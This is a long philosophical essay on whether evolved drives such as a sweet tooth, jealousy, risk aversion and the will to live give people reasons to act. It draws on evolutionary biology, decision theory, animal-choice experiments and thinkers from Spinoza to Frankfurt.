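Foot's theory has difficulty with bad behaviour that does have a role in survival or reproduction. "The new male kills the cubs" is a true description of how lions live, and killing them helps him to reproduce. If human beings turned out to be disposed to attack a neighbouring group whenever they safely outnumbered it, and our species had usually gained territory this way, Foot's theory might imply that a peaceful person is defective. Foot could answer that human good isn't only survival and reproduction, and Rosalind Hursthouse, who developed a similar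 theory, says that human beings characteristically act as they can see reason to. But then people must judge what they have reason to do in order to decide which natural tendencies belong to a good life.

John McDowell makes a related point by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can still ask why it should help when it could stay behind and share the meat. Foot would say that something is wrong with a wolf that won't help. She may be right, but the wolf could agree with her without learning whether it has a reason to help.

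### What the drives were good for

Shaw's argument moves from what desires did for our ancestors (step 1) to a claim about us (step 6). Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that natural selection has no foresight, so it can't have adapted organisms to conditions that hadn't yet arisen. Present behaviour is adaptive only to the extent that present conditions resemble ancestral ones. In their words, a person's psychological adaptations respond to the present "only as a version of the past". For example, a hedgehog rolls into a ball when it senses danger, which helps protect it from foxes but not from cars.

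Tooby and Cosmides were criticising biologists who explained behaviour by showing how it maximises fitness now. One of these biologists, Austin Hughes, thought it weak method to appeal to past advantages. Tooby and Cosmides trace the disagreement to a confusion between natural selection and the pursuit of goals. Selection looks a little like goal pursuit, and some parts of the mind do pursue goals, so people can mistakenly conclude that organisms are trying to maximise their fitness. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) instead called organisms "adaptation-executers", meaning that they carry out the routines that worked for their ancestors, whatever those routines lead to now.

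Someone might reply that this contrast is false, since a chess program only executes instructions but also plays to win. But the program can play well in positions that no programmer foresaw because it assesses each one by how promising it is. The man's taste for fudge doesn't depend on how many descendants eating it will bring him. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives a similar example. If taste worked to maximise fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

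Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* how drives came to work this way. Eating sugary food in autumn helped an animal to store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No animal could work that out, but it could find sweet things pleasant and learn where to get them. Selection therefore favoured brains that rewarded immediate outcomes reliably linked to having descendants much later. Brains capable of planning evolved long afterwards, and they planned how to get the same rewards. Yudkowsky argues that a creature that cared only about its genes wouldn't need hunger, because it would eat on learning that starving creatures have no young. It would also lose interest in sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of passing on its genes. Nobody had the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the copies of one's genes that relatives pass on, until the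 twentieth century.

When the man in the market wants the strawberries, the old connection between sweetness and what his body can use still largely holds. When he wants the fudge, he is responding to the same sweetness, and fudge does supply the energy that sweetness used to signal. But energy is no longer scarce, and if he already eats too much, more of it will harm him. As a value-based theorist would point out, he may still have a good reason to buy a piece, since he will enjoy it. But he doesn't have the further reason his ancestors would have had, which is that they needed the energy.

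Sexual desire spread because sex led to children, but, as Yudkowsky observes, the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it could lead to conception. A couple who use contraception prevent the result that explains why they have the desire. If a desire's function determined what there was reason to do, contraception would remove the reason to have sex, much as a drug that stopped people absorbing food would remove the main reason to eat. Yet the couple may enjoy each other, feel closer and be glad afterwards.

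Shaw could say that mating is one of the functions of sexual desire, and that the couple do mate. But a biologist can describe what sexual desire is for as having sex, having children or passing on genes, and each description is correct at its own level. Shaw's theory works for the couple if their reasons concern having sex rather than passing on genes, and to know whether they do, we have to ask what is good for the couple. The two cases also show that a desire can fulfil its function without doing the person good, and can do good without fulfilling its function. Fudge provides the energy that a sweet tooth exists to obtain but may do the man no good, while the couple's desire may do them a lot of good even though it fails to produce children.

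### Genes and persons

Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), described bodies as vehicles that genes build and that help to copy those genes. He also wrote that humans alone can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", and later added that people do so in a small way whenever they use contraception. "Tyranny" is a metaphor, since genes have no desires and give no orders. His point is that a person who understands how her drives helped her genes spread has no obligation to keep spreading them.

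"Rebellion" may be too strong a word for what the couple do. They are following one evolved desire and using an evolved ability to plan, much as Yudkowsky's Salk fought one evolved feeling with others. They probably aren't thinking about genes.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed Dawkins's idea into an account of rationality in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He separates goals that serve the person from goals that serve only the genes. Often one act serves both, as when somebody pulls a hand out of a fire. But a honeybee that stings a large animal to defend the hive tears its own body and dies. The sting helps copies of the bee's genes in its relatives but does nothing for the bee itself. People, unlike bees, can notice such a conflict. Stanovich concludes that psychologists shouldn't call a choice rational merely because it is adaptive, since that would mean judging people by how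 well they serve their genes.

Stanovich also thinks some mental processes are more likely than others to serve the genes at the person's expense. Older, automatic responses react to particular cues in fixed ways. Reflective thinking is more like a vehicle on Mars. Signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, so engineers can't steer the vehicle from moment to moment and have to give it general aims and let it work out the details. Reflective thinking has similar freedom, and can pursue aims that have little to do with reproduction. When an automatic response conflicts with reflective thinking, Stanovich expects the automatic response to be more likely to sacrifice the person's interests.

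It isn't always obvious which goals are the person's own, though. The man wants to eat the fudge and to lose weight, and both desires are his. Stanovich appeals here to Frankfurt's idea that people can care about which of their desires move them. If the man wishes his craving wouldn't win, that is some reason to side with his diet. But he may have picked up the wish to be thin from advertisements. Stanovich accepts this and thinks people should examine the goals they get from their culture as critically as the ones they get from their genes. So distinguishing what serves a person's genes from what serves the person doesn't show that the automatic desire is the one to distrust.

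### When to trust a drive

The argument from function supports only a presumption in favor of following a drive. If a drive helped our ancestors by leading them to something that is also good for us, and the relevant conditions haven't changed much, it is reasonable to follow it until we have a reason not to. Some drives deserve this trust more than others, and one difference may be whether they respond to the state of the body or to something outside it.

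Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, discusses Kim Sterelny's argument that signals inside the body tend to be honest. Animals often deceive one another, as when predators catch male fireflies by copying the flashes of females of their species. But the parts of a single body gain nothing by misleading one another, so selection should make signals of thirst or cold clearer and easier to act on. Spurrett replies that there are limits to how clear such signals can become. Even a modest version of Sterelny's argument, however, would explain why thirst is usually more trustworthy than a sweet tooth. Confectioners can exploit a sweet tooth by displaying foods far sweeter than a strawberry, but they can't change the concentration of a person's blood from a distance.

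Thirst can even be a better guide than expert advice. For years, coaches told many marathon runners to drink before they felt thirsty, and some drank so much that the sodium in their blood fell dangerously low. Christopher Almond and colleagues (2005) found low sodium in 13 per cent of the runners they tested at the 2002 Boston Marathon. In 2015, an international panel of specialists advised athletes to drink when they are thirsty. Thirst is a poor guide for the patient waiting for her operation, because the danger of drinking does not depend on how much water her body needs.

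A change in the environment can weaken the presumption considerably. Suppose that people crave something sweet on 95 per cent of the occasions when they are short of energy and on 60 per cent of the occasions when they aren't. If they are short of energy half the time, then in every 1,000 occasions they have 475 cravings when they need energy and 300 when they don't, so a craving signals a real need about 61 per cent of the time. If they are short of energy only one time in twenty, the figures are about 48 and 570, and a craving signals a need about 8 per cent of the time. The drive is the same in both cases, but it is a poor guide in the second because food is plentiful.

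Living in conditions like those in which a drive evolved does not make the drive a good guide, however, if it was never much good for the person who had it. Jealous rage may have spread because men who attacked their rivals fathered more children, even if many of them were injured or killed. A jealous man today could face much the same situation, and attacking his rival might still help spread his genes. But he would have no more reason to attack than if conditions had changed completely.

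## Does natural selection favour rational choice?

A defender of evolved drives can treat jealous rage as an exception. Selection has been punishing bad choices for hundreds of millions of years, he may say, so the drives that survived it should mostly be sound. Pinsof's claim that an animal with a long record of survival is a rational animal has the same shape. The argument goes roughly like this:

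1. Creatures that chose irrationally left fewer descendants than creatures that chose rationally.
2. So selection has kept the drives that lead to rational choices.
3. So it is rational to act on the drives that selection has kept.

Biologists have studied both premises in mathematical models and in starlings, worms and flies. What their results mean for the argument depends on how we understand "rational".

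### Three meanings of "rational"

In 2006 the Oxford zoologist Alex Kacelnik pointed out that different disciplines use the word "rational" differently. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a decision rational if the person reasoned well in reaching it. Economists ignore the reasoning and call choices rational if they are consistent, as if they all came from a single set of preferences. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness across the circumstances in which it evolved.

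A monk who thinks hard about his vocation and keeps his vows for fifty years may reason well and choose consistently, but he leaves no descendants. A worm with 302 nerve cells can be very good at leaving descendants without reasoning at all. An animal that always preferred pebbles to seeds, and big pebbles to small ones, would be consistent but would starve. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) credits Kacelnik and two colleagues with showing that economists' consistency conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour.

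If "rational" has its biological meaning throughout, premise 1 is nearly a truism, and the conclusion is only that our drives used to raise fitness. A defender of a stronger conclusion has to show that maximising fitness also produces good reasoning or consistent choice. Consistency is easier to test, because economists have defined it precisely.

Their definition comes from expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. They showed that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If she gives a full harvest a utility of 10, half a harvest 7 and no harvest 0, she will take a certain half (7) over an even chance of all or nothing (5). One condition is transitivity,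 which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Another is that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles mustn't reverse her preference between them. The utilities represent preferences she already has, so the theory doesn't prescribe what she should want.

There is some reason to expect selection to favour transitive choice. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps she has the fruit she started with and is three pence poorer. But animals seldom face such trades, and selection can do little about a mistake that has almost no effect on survival or reproduction.

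### Good years and bad years

Fitness is hard to maximise because a type that leaves more offspring on average can still grow more slowly in the long run. For example, an annual plant might have two inherited types. Plants of the variable type leave 3 offspring each in a good year and 0.5 on average in a bad one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Plants of the steady type always leave 1.5. The variable type has the higher average, (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75, but population growth multiplies from year to year. A good year and a bad year together multiply the variable type by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the steady type by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. So the variable type typically grows by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, a year (its geometric mean), compared with 1.5 for the steady type.

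After ten years, five of them good, a variable plant has about 8 descendants and a steady plant about 58. The variable type is ahead only if at least seven of the ten years were good, which has a probability of about 17 per cent. After fifty years, the probability that it is ahead is about 6 per cent.

Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, prove a general version of this result. They assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, with generations that don't overlap, in which each individual chooses once between two lotteries. Everyone who picks the same lottery in the same generation gets the same result. Under these assumptions, the type with the higher geometric mean eventually takes over. This depends on the shared luck. If each plant's luck were independent, a large population of the variable type would always contain both lucky and unlucky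 plants, so it would grow by a factor of 1.75 a year and win.

Ranking options by their geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the average of their logarithms, so a creature that did this would satisfy expected utility theory. Selection favours consistent choice here, but the choice it favours is the one that is best for the type over many generations. A plant that could choose and wanted as many offspring as possible for itself would choose to be variable instead.

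The conflict is sharper in a model where individuals choose at random. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* gives each individual an inherited probability of taking one of two actions, and concludes that behaviour can be irrational for the individual without being irrational for the population. Suppose that birds can nest in a valley or on a ridge, and that three years in four are dry. In dry years, valley nests produce 3 chicks per bird and ridge nests none. In wet years, ridge nests produce 3 and valley nests none. Any one bird has the best chance of chicks in the valley, but a type that always nests there dies out in the first wet year. The type whose members each nest on the ridge with a probability of one in four grows fastest, by a factor of about 1.71 a year. A bird that feels the urge to nest on the ridge has inherited it from successful ancestors, but if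 it wants chicks it would do better to ignore the urge.

### Refusing a bad offer

Selection can also favour a disposition to make choices that leave a person worse off when she makes them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 units and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose everyone knows that Ann refuses any offer below 4 and Beth accepts any offer above zero. A proposer who must offer whole units and wants to keep as many as possible will offer Ann 4 and Beth 1. If anger at low offers is heritable and having more units helps people raise children, that anger will spread.

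Now suppose that a careless proposer offers Ann 3, and nobody else will ever learn how she responds. Her reputation explains why she usually gets 4, but refusing this offer can't improve her reputation, so she would give up 3 units and gain nothing.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that anger, guilt and love may have evolved because they bind people in this way. In one example, Smith is tempted to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Getting it back through the courts would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so Smith expects a calculating Jones to let it go. But if Smith can tell that Jones would go to court out of outrage, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones doesn't have to sue.

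A readiness to refuse low offers brings better offers only if other people know about it. Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund (2000) modelled a population in which each player inherits an amount to offer and a minimum to accept. When proposers knew nothing about responders, both amounts evolved towards zero. When proposers could sometimes find out what a responder had accepted before, fair offers and high minimums evolved. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), described another way a readiness to refuse can last. If nearly everyone already offers equal shares and nobody makes low offers, a readiness to refuse them is no disadvantage. In his models this happened only from some starting populations.

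The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit argued against this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with a case he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. When the robber hurts him or threatens the children, he begs the robber to carry on, so threats become useless. It was rational to take the drug, but it doesn't follow that it is rational to beg the robber to hurt his children. Ann's refusal may be similar, since a person can benefit from being disposed to refuse even when the refusal itself does not benefit them.

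A defender of Ann can say she would rather have nothing than be treated with contempt. If so, refusing gets her what she most wants, so she is consistent. A value-based theorist might add that unfairness is worth resisting even at some loss. Both replies seem reasonable, but, as with the urge to hit back on the railway platform, neither depends on where her temper came from.

### What animals choose

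If selection produced consistent choosers, other animals should choose consistently too. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik trained twelve wild-caught starlings to peck at two coloured keys. Each bird learned to use one key when it was hungry and the other when it had recently eaten. Both keys always gave identical food. Given a choice, the birds preferred the key they had learned to use when hungry.

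It would make sense to value a meal more while hungry, but according to Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, starlings prefer the food source they associate with greater hunger whether or not they are hungry when they choose. Some prefer it even when it makes them wait longer for their food. People may do something similar. A hiker who eats soup at a café after walking twenty miles in the rain may recommend it for years, although the soup next door, which she tried after a large lunch, is just as good.

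Other experiments look for circular preferences, where an animal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put between 100 and 200 nematode worms in the middle of a dish, with a different smell or taste on either side, and counted where they went. They tested 28 options in all 378 pairings. In one set of three smells, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent, so the experimenters retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. These worms now mostly chose diacetyl, which suggests that the circle did not come only from combining worms with different preferences. The cause seems to be in the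 worms' senses, because a moderate background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole repel them, but trimethylthiazole had no such effect on diacetyl.

Such circles were rare, however. The researchers could confidently classify 243 sets of three different substances, and 3 per cent of these were fully circular. If the direction of each preference had been random, about a quarter would have been. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, a 2023 study, found that the same species chose between foods as if it were maximising utility, in a stricter test that varied the amounts of food as well as the kinds.

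Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, let male flies choose between females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 pairings. The choices formed a consistent ranking in 95 per cent of the sets of three lines. But each male chose only once, so this result describes the population, not individual flies. The males' favourites also tended to have the most offspring, but only when the researchers excluded one line of very fertile females that the males didn't much like.

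An experiment can also make a consistent animal look inconsistent. Several studies had reported that adding a poor third option, a decoy, changes an animal's preference between two better ones, which shouldn't happen if the animal values each option separately. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, gave starlings a choice between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. The birds' preference seemed to depend on the decoy, but one decoy also fed them less, and the researchers showed separately that birds on shorter rations lean further towards the larger meal. When they gave extra food to make up the difference, they could no longer detect any effect of the decoys. With only six birds in each group, they could have missed a small effect, and they don't claim that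 hunger explains every such result. Still, a preference that changes with hunger isn't inconsistent, and hunger seems to explain these starlings' choices.

Hunger may even make choices more consistent. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey called Ada who had several circular preferences between foods when she was full. This is a small point in favour of evolved drives. But an animal can consistently choose the wrong food, so consistency doesn't show that hunger is a good guide to what to eat.

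### Biases that fit their setting

Defenders of evolved minds often reply that the fault lies with the laboratory tests. Cosmides and Tooby called evolved reasoning "better than rational" for the problems it evolved to solve. Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to find out whether every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is D and 7, which usually fewer than a quarter of people give. But when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, about three-quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats. Critics answer that the tasks differ, since people test whether a rule is true in the first puzzle and look for who is breaking it in the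 second.

Ecological rationality is the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which it evolved. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, discuss two explanations of why animals seem to choose badly. A rule that worked well where it evolved may work badly in the laboratory, or the animal may be choosing well and the scientists may be wrong about which choice is best.

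Scientists can easily make this mistake when they study one choice but the animal faces a series of them. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an individual that maximises its gains can have circular preferences and can respond to options that look irrelevant. Take a builder who renovates one house at a time. House A would earn her £10,000 in a month, and house B would earn her £30,000 in six months, but someone else will buy B if she doesn't take it today. She chooses B. If there is also a house C, which would earn £28,000 in six months and whose seller will wait a month, she should choose A, because she can do A and then C and earn £38,000. Her choice between A and B has reversed because of an option that she ranks below B. This is consistent because she is choosing between plans rather than houses.

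*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), by the same group, shows that an unchosen option can also work as insurance. A well-fed animal should avoid a rich feeding place that has predators. But if it knows the place exists, it can let its reserves run lower, because it can feed there in an emergency. That changes which of the safer places is best for it today.

In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in the same way why an animal might behave as if there were fewer predators than there are. Suppose a vole has to survive a hundred days before it can breed, and it can't tell whether its wood has many predators or few. In a dangerous wood, a bold vole has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day and a timid one 95 per cent. In a safe wood, the figures are 99.9 per cent for the bold vole and 99.5 per cent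 for the timid one, which eats less. If half the woods are dangerous, the timid vole is more likely to survive its first day. But hardly any vole lasts a hundred days in a dangerous wood, so its chance of breeding depends almost entirely on how well it survives in a safe one. Overall, the bold vole has a 45 per cent chance of living to breed and the timid vole 31 per cent. A careful reasoner who wanted to breed would therefore choose to be bold too, even though the choice looks optimistic.

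In all these cases, the apparent mistake is a good choice. Other biases are good rules that give bad results in a new environment. The starlings preferred whatever had fed them when they were hungry. Fawcett and colleagues explain this by supposing that food supplies change slowly between rich and poor, and that a bird can't observe the change directly. Hunger is then a sign of poor conditions. Choosing well matters most when food is scarce, so a bird does better if it learns more from meals eaten when hungry. Starlings will also give up food to find out early whether food is coming, even when they can't use the information, according to *Irrational choice and the value of information*. If they could use it, for example by leaving to look elsewhere, the same preference would get them the most food.

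People's belief in winning streaks may have a similar origin. Berries grow in clumps, so someone who has just found one is more likely to find another nearby, but each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the last. A gambler who raises her stake after three wins is applying a rule that may have helped her ancestors find food. The rule's past success doesn't make her bet a good one, and if she knows how the wheel works, she has no good reason to think it does.

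One can also easily invent a past environment that would make any given bias look sensible. Fawcett and colleagues ask for models that predict which species should have a bias and how strongly. For example, animals that depend on short-lived patches of fruit or nectar should show some biases more than animals that graze on grass. So far, studies have found that bees, starlings and various mammals react to a reward partly by comparing it with earlier ones, but studies of goldfish, toads and pigeons have not found this. The difference may come from how these animals feed or from their ancestry.

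### Models in which preferences evolve

Economists and biologists also build models in which selection acts on what individuals want or believe, not directly on what they do, and individuals rationally pursue what they want. Ann's hatred of low offers is a natural example, since it can spread because of how other people respond to it. As with Frank's account of anger, much depends on whether others can see the preference. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) found that when players can't observe one another's preferences, nobody in a stable outcome could gain materially by acting differently.

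*Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) applies the idea to beliefs. Players in a group can each pay 1 unit into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. If there are five players and the pot triples, each unit paid in returns only 0.6 to the payer, so a selfish player with accurate beliefs pays nothing. Yet all five would be better off if everyone paid in, since each would gain 2 instead of nothing. In the model, players inherit beliefs about the cost and the benefit, and pay in whenever they believe the benefit is larger. Types of player with different beliefs can coexist, with some exploiting others. Every player reasons correctly from its beliefs, but many of those beliefs are false.

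Even in a model where everyone is rational by design, selection doesn't ensure that anyone sees the situation accurately. Such models also can't show that selection produces rational choice, because rational choice is one of their assumptions.

Fan and colleagues use their model of risk to explain a violation of expected utility theory that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 82 per cent of people preferred $2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utilities fit both choices. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is more than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and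 the second implies that it is less.

Fan and colleagues suggest that people treat important choices as selection treats matters of life and death, and so avoid risk, but go by simple averages when little is at stake. Their model assigns each choice a number between 0 and 1 for how much attention it gets. Someone whose starting wealth is equivalent to $14,000 will make both popular choices if her attention is above 0.843 for the first and below it for the second. They call this "evolutionary rationality". But the model lets her standard change between two choices about nearly the same sums, and it does not specify how much attention either deserves. It may describe what people do, but it gives someone who has noticed the inconsistency no reason to keep it.

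### What a record of selection is evidence for

Even the claim that selection raises fitness needs some care. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that many biologists treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, while the idea that selection maximises fitness is unpopular in population genetics. The sickle-cell gene illustrates one difficulty. People with a single copy are protected against malaria, but on average half the children of two such people have either two copies or none, so selection can't give everyone the best combination.

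A long series of victories also need not add up to steady improvement. Each new form can beat the one before it, and the last can still lose to the first. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes yeast, infected with a "killer" virus, that evolved in the laboratory until it was less fit than its ancestors. A drive that has passed selection has beaten only the rivals it met, in the conditions in which it met them.

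That is still some evidence in the drive's favour. But as with the sweet tooth, how far the drive should guide someone now depends on her circumstances and aims.

Suppose a farmer has inherited a strong dislike of risk, which spread because cautious lineages grew faster over a mix of good and bad years. She can plant a risky variety that triples her seed in a good year and halves it in a bad one, or a steady variety that always yields one and a half times what she sowed. Good and bad years are equally likely. If she has plenty of land and resows her whole harvest every year, her gains and losses multiply, and the risky variety has only about a 17 per cent chance of leaving her with more seed after ten years. She is right to be cautious. But if she sows one sack a year and sells the harvest, her yields add up instead. Over ten years the risky variety then yields 17.5 sacks on average, against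 15 for the steady one, and has only about a 17 per cent chance of yielding less. Unless she badly needs a steady income, she should then choose the risky variety, even though her caution evolved in the same way in both cases.

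## Is the drive to survive a reason to go on living?

How far the farmer should follow her inherited caution depends on her goals. The drive to survive looks like an exception, because a person must be alive to pursue any goal.

A woman's dinghy capsizes a mile off the coast, and she clings to the hull for four hours before a lifeboat finds her. When a friend asks what kept her going, she might say that she wanted to see her daughter again and finish the boat she is building in the garage. Her reasons to live would then lie in what her life contains. But she might instead say that she just wanted to live and thought of nothing else, in which case perhaps the drive to survive was itself reason enough.

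### Striving and blind will

Some philosophers have thought that the drive is more basic than anything a person might want to live for. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, in *Ethics* (1677), argued roughly like this:

1. Nothing can be destroyed except by something outside it, because a thing's definition sets out what it is and includes nothing that would abolish it.
2. So nothing contains anything that could destroy it.
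3. So each thing opposes whatever could destroy it, and as far as it can it "endeavours to persist in its own being".
4. This endeavour is the thing's essence.

Spinoza called the endeavour "desire" when people are conscious of it. He held that we judge things good because we want them, not the other way round. On this view the sailor's striving to live needs no justification, because all her judgements about what is good come from it.

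Step 1 is doubtful, since a candle seems to burn itself out. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because a pebble may contain nothing that would destroy it and still not resist being ground into sand. Living things do resist destruction, but natural selection explains this better than their definitions do. If pebbles strive too, striving can't be enough to give anything a reason, because pebbles don't have reasons.

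The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer agreed that the will to live is basic but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The World as Will and Idea*, he pointed out that animals flee from danger without knowing what death is, so their attachment to life can't come from judging that life is worth living. They behave "not as drawn from in front, but as impelled from behind", and he thought people do too. He also thought that life is short and of doubtful worth, so he called our attachment to it "irrational and blind".

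An attachment to life might be irrational because no reasoning produced it, or because it goes against reason. Schopenhauer's observation about animals supports only the first claim. The second depends on his low opinion of life, but he gives little evidence for that opinion beyond quoting other pessimists and wits, and most people say in surveys that they are happy.

One philosopher who thought the will to live was basic treated it as the source of all value, and another treated it as a compulsion. So we can't tell from how basic the drive is whether it gave the sailor a reason to hold on.

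### Wanting to live for something

In *Fear of Death and the Will to Live*, Cochrane says he thinks the will to live is the sum of a person's categorical desires, Bernard Williams's term, rather than something basic. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to be alive to fulfil it, as the sailor's wish to see her daughter grow up does. A conditional desire is one she has only on the assumption that she will be alive. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of someone who wants to go on wearing youthful clothes if he lives into his nineties. That desire gives him no reason to reach ninety, whereas wanting to travel the world gives him a reason to stay alive to do it.

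Cochrane can explain why people cling to hard lives without supposing that a single blind will drives them. A hard life leaves many desires unsatisfied, and people don't usually give up a desire just because it is frustrated. He adds that the body's cells keep themselves going without any grand sense of life, and that hunger and thirst are desires only for food and water. James made a similar point about the cat that avoids falling off walls.

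He also thinks the will to live takes very little to sustain. He cites studies in which deaths from natural causes rose just after festivals such as Christmas and Passover, as if people had held on for them. That evidence is shaky. A 2004 review of such studies by Judith Skala and Kenneth Freedland found little support for the idea that people can postpone death. But the sailor's case doesn't depend on it, since few would doubt that she can grip a hull for longer if she has something to look forward to.

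Williams's distinction is a problem for anyone who wants to base reasons to live on evolved drives. Hunger and thirst are standard examples of conditional desires. The sailor wants water if she is going to be alive, and this doesn't give her a reason to be alive. So the drives that do most to keep people alive from day to day would be among those that give them no reason to go on living. Cochrane, however, counts everyday desires for food and drink towards the will to live, and he seems partly right. In her third hour in the water, the sailor may want a bacon sandwich more than anything, and the thought of it may help her hold on. But then she is looking forward to something good, and isn't simply hungry.

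### Loving life

Williams thought that a person's projects propel her into the future and give her a reason to live. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that this is backwards, and that people want worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. When we hear that a man defended himself against an attacker, we don't ask about his projects before agreeing that he had a reason to do so.

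Frankfurt says that people love living, "presumably as an outcome of natural selection". By love he means an involuntary concern for something for its own sake. It needn't involve enjoyment, and many people endure great suffering to stay alive. He holds that love creates reasons rather than being based on them. A child's needs give parents reasons to act because they love the child, and they don't usually love the child for being exceptional. In the same way, the sailor's love of life gives her a reason to hold on, even if she has no reason for loving it.

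This comes close to saying that an evolved drive is a reason, but Frankfurt denies that any desire gives a reason just by existing. He says a desire gives a person the problem of whether to accept it as her own. A violent impulse that comes from nowhere and horrifies her gives her no reason to act on it, not even a weak one. He also says that anything can cause love. So natural selection may explain why nearly everyone loves life, but someone who came to love it in some other way would have the same reasons to go on living.

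Gorman may also be unfair to Williams. In passages Gorman quotes, Williams says that people usually have a whole network of projects, not one, and that "the mere hope of other things" may keep someone going. He also allows that a categorical desire can be very general and vague, so simply wanting to go on living could be one. They would then disagree only about whether that general desire or the particular ones come first. The answer may vary, since the sailor might think about her daughter for the first hour and only about not letting go by the fourth.

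Frankfurt goes further and argues that nothing, including life, is important in itself. On his view, a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since some differences are trivial. But then we need to know what makes that difference important, and so on without end. He thinks this regress stops only when we reach something a person cares about. A value-based theorist can answer that it stops sooner, at things like friendship or freedom from agony, which don't need to make some further difference in order to matter. The regress shows that something has to matter without further explanation, but not that it can matter only because someone cares about it.

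### A means to nearly everything

The survival argument holds that anyone with a goal has a reason to stay alive, because survival is a means to that goal. On this view, survival matters as much as the goals it serves, so the will to live doesn't have to be basic.

That gives almost everybody a strong reason to go on living, because so many goals depend on survival. Even people who don't yet know what they want can have this reason, just as someone may sensibly save money before deciding what to spend it on. The sailor will have goals in ten years that she can't predict now. On a value-based theory, those goals already give her a reason to survive if they will be worth pursuing. If all reasons come from present desires, they give her one only if she now cares about her own future, as people nearly always do.

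A means can't be worth more than everything it is a means to, which is why people can rationally risk their lives for others. Suppose the lifeboat can't launch without its helmsman, and that going out adds 1 in 10,000 to his risk of dying but raises the sailor's chance of survival from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. Her chance of survival then rises by 8,000 times as much as his falls, so he should go if her life matters to him even one eight-thousandth as much as his own. If rescuing people is one of the things he most wants to do with his life, then by staying ashore he would protect his life but give up something he wants it for. Frankfurt reaches a similar conclusion from love, since loving someone gives a person reasons that can take precedence over their other reasons.

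Anyone who thinks the drive to survive always gives a decisive reason has to call the helmsman irrational. But he wears a lifejacket, watches the weather and fully intends to come home, so he isn't indifferent to his life.

Still, it seems wrong to treat being alive purely as a tool. Money is separate from the things it buys, but for the sailor, seeing her daughter or feeling the sun on her back the next morning is part of being alive. A value-based theorist can therefore accept that survival is useful for nearly everything and add that much of what makes life good isn't a goal anyone sets out to achieve.

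### Is it rational to fear death?

If survival matters because of what life contains, it should be easy to say what is bad about dying. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, denied that being dead is bad for anyone:

1. Good and evil require awareness.
2. Death is the end of all awareness.
3. So death is neither good nor evil for the person who has died.
4. It is foolish to be distressed in advance by something that won't be bad when it comes.

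He meant being dead, not dying, which can be painful. Nor was he recommending death. He thought understanding the argument makes mortal life more enjoyable because it takes away the craving for an endless one, and he wrote in the same letter that a wise person does not reject life.

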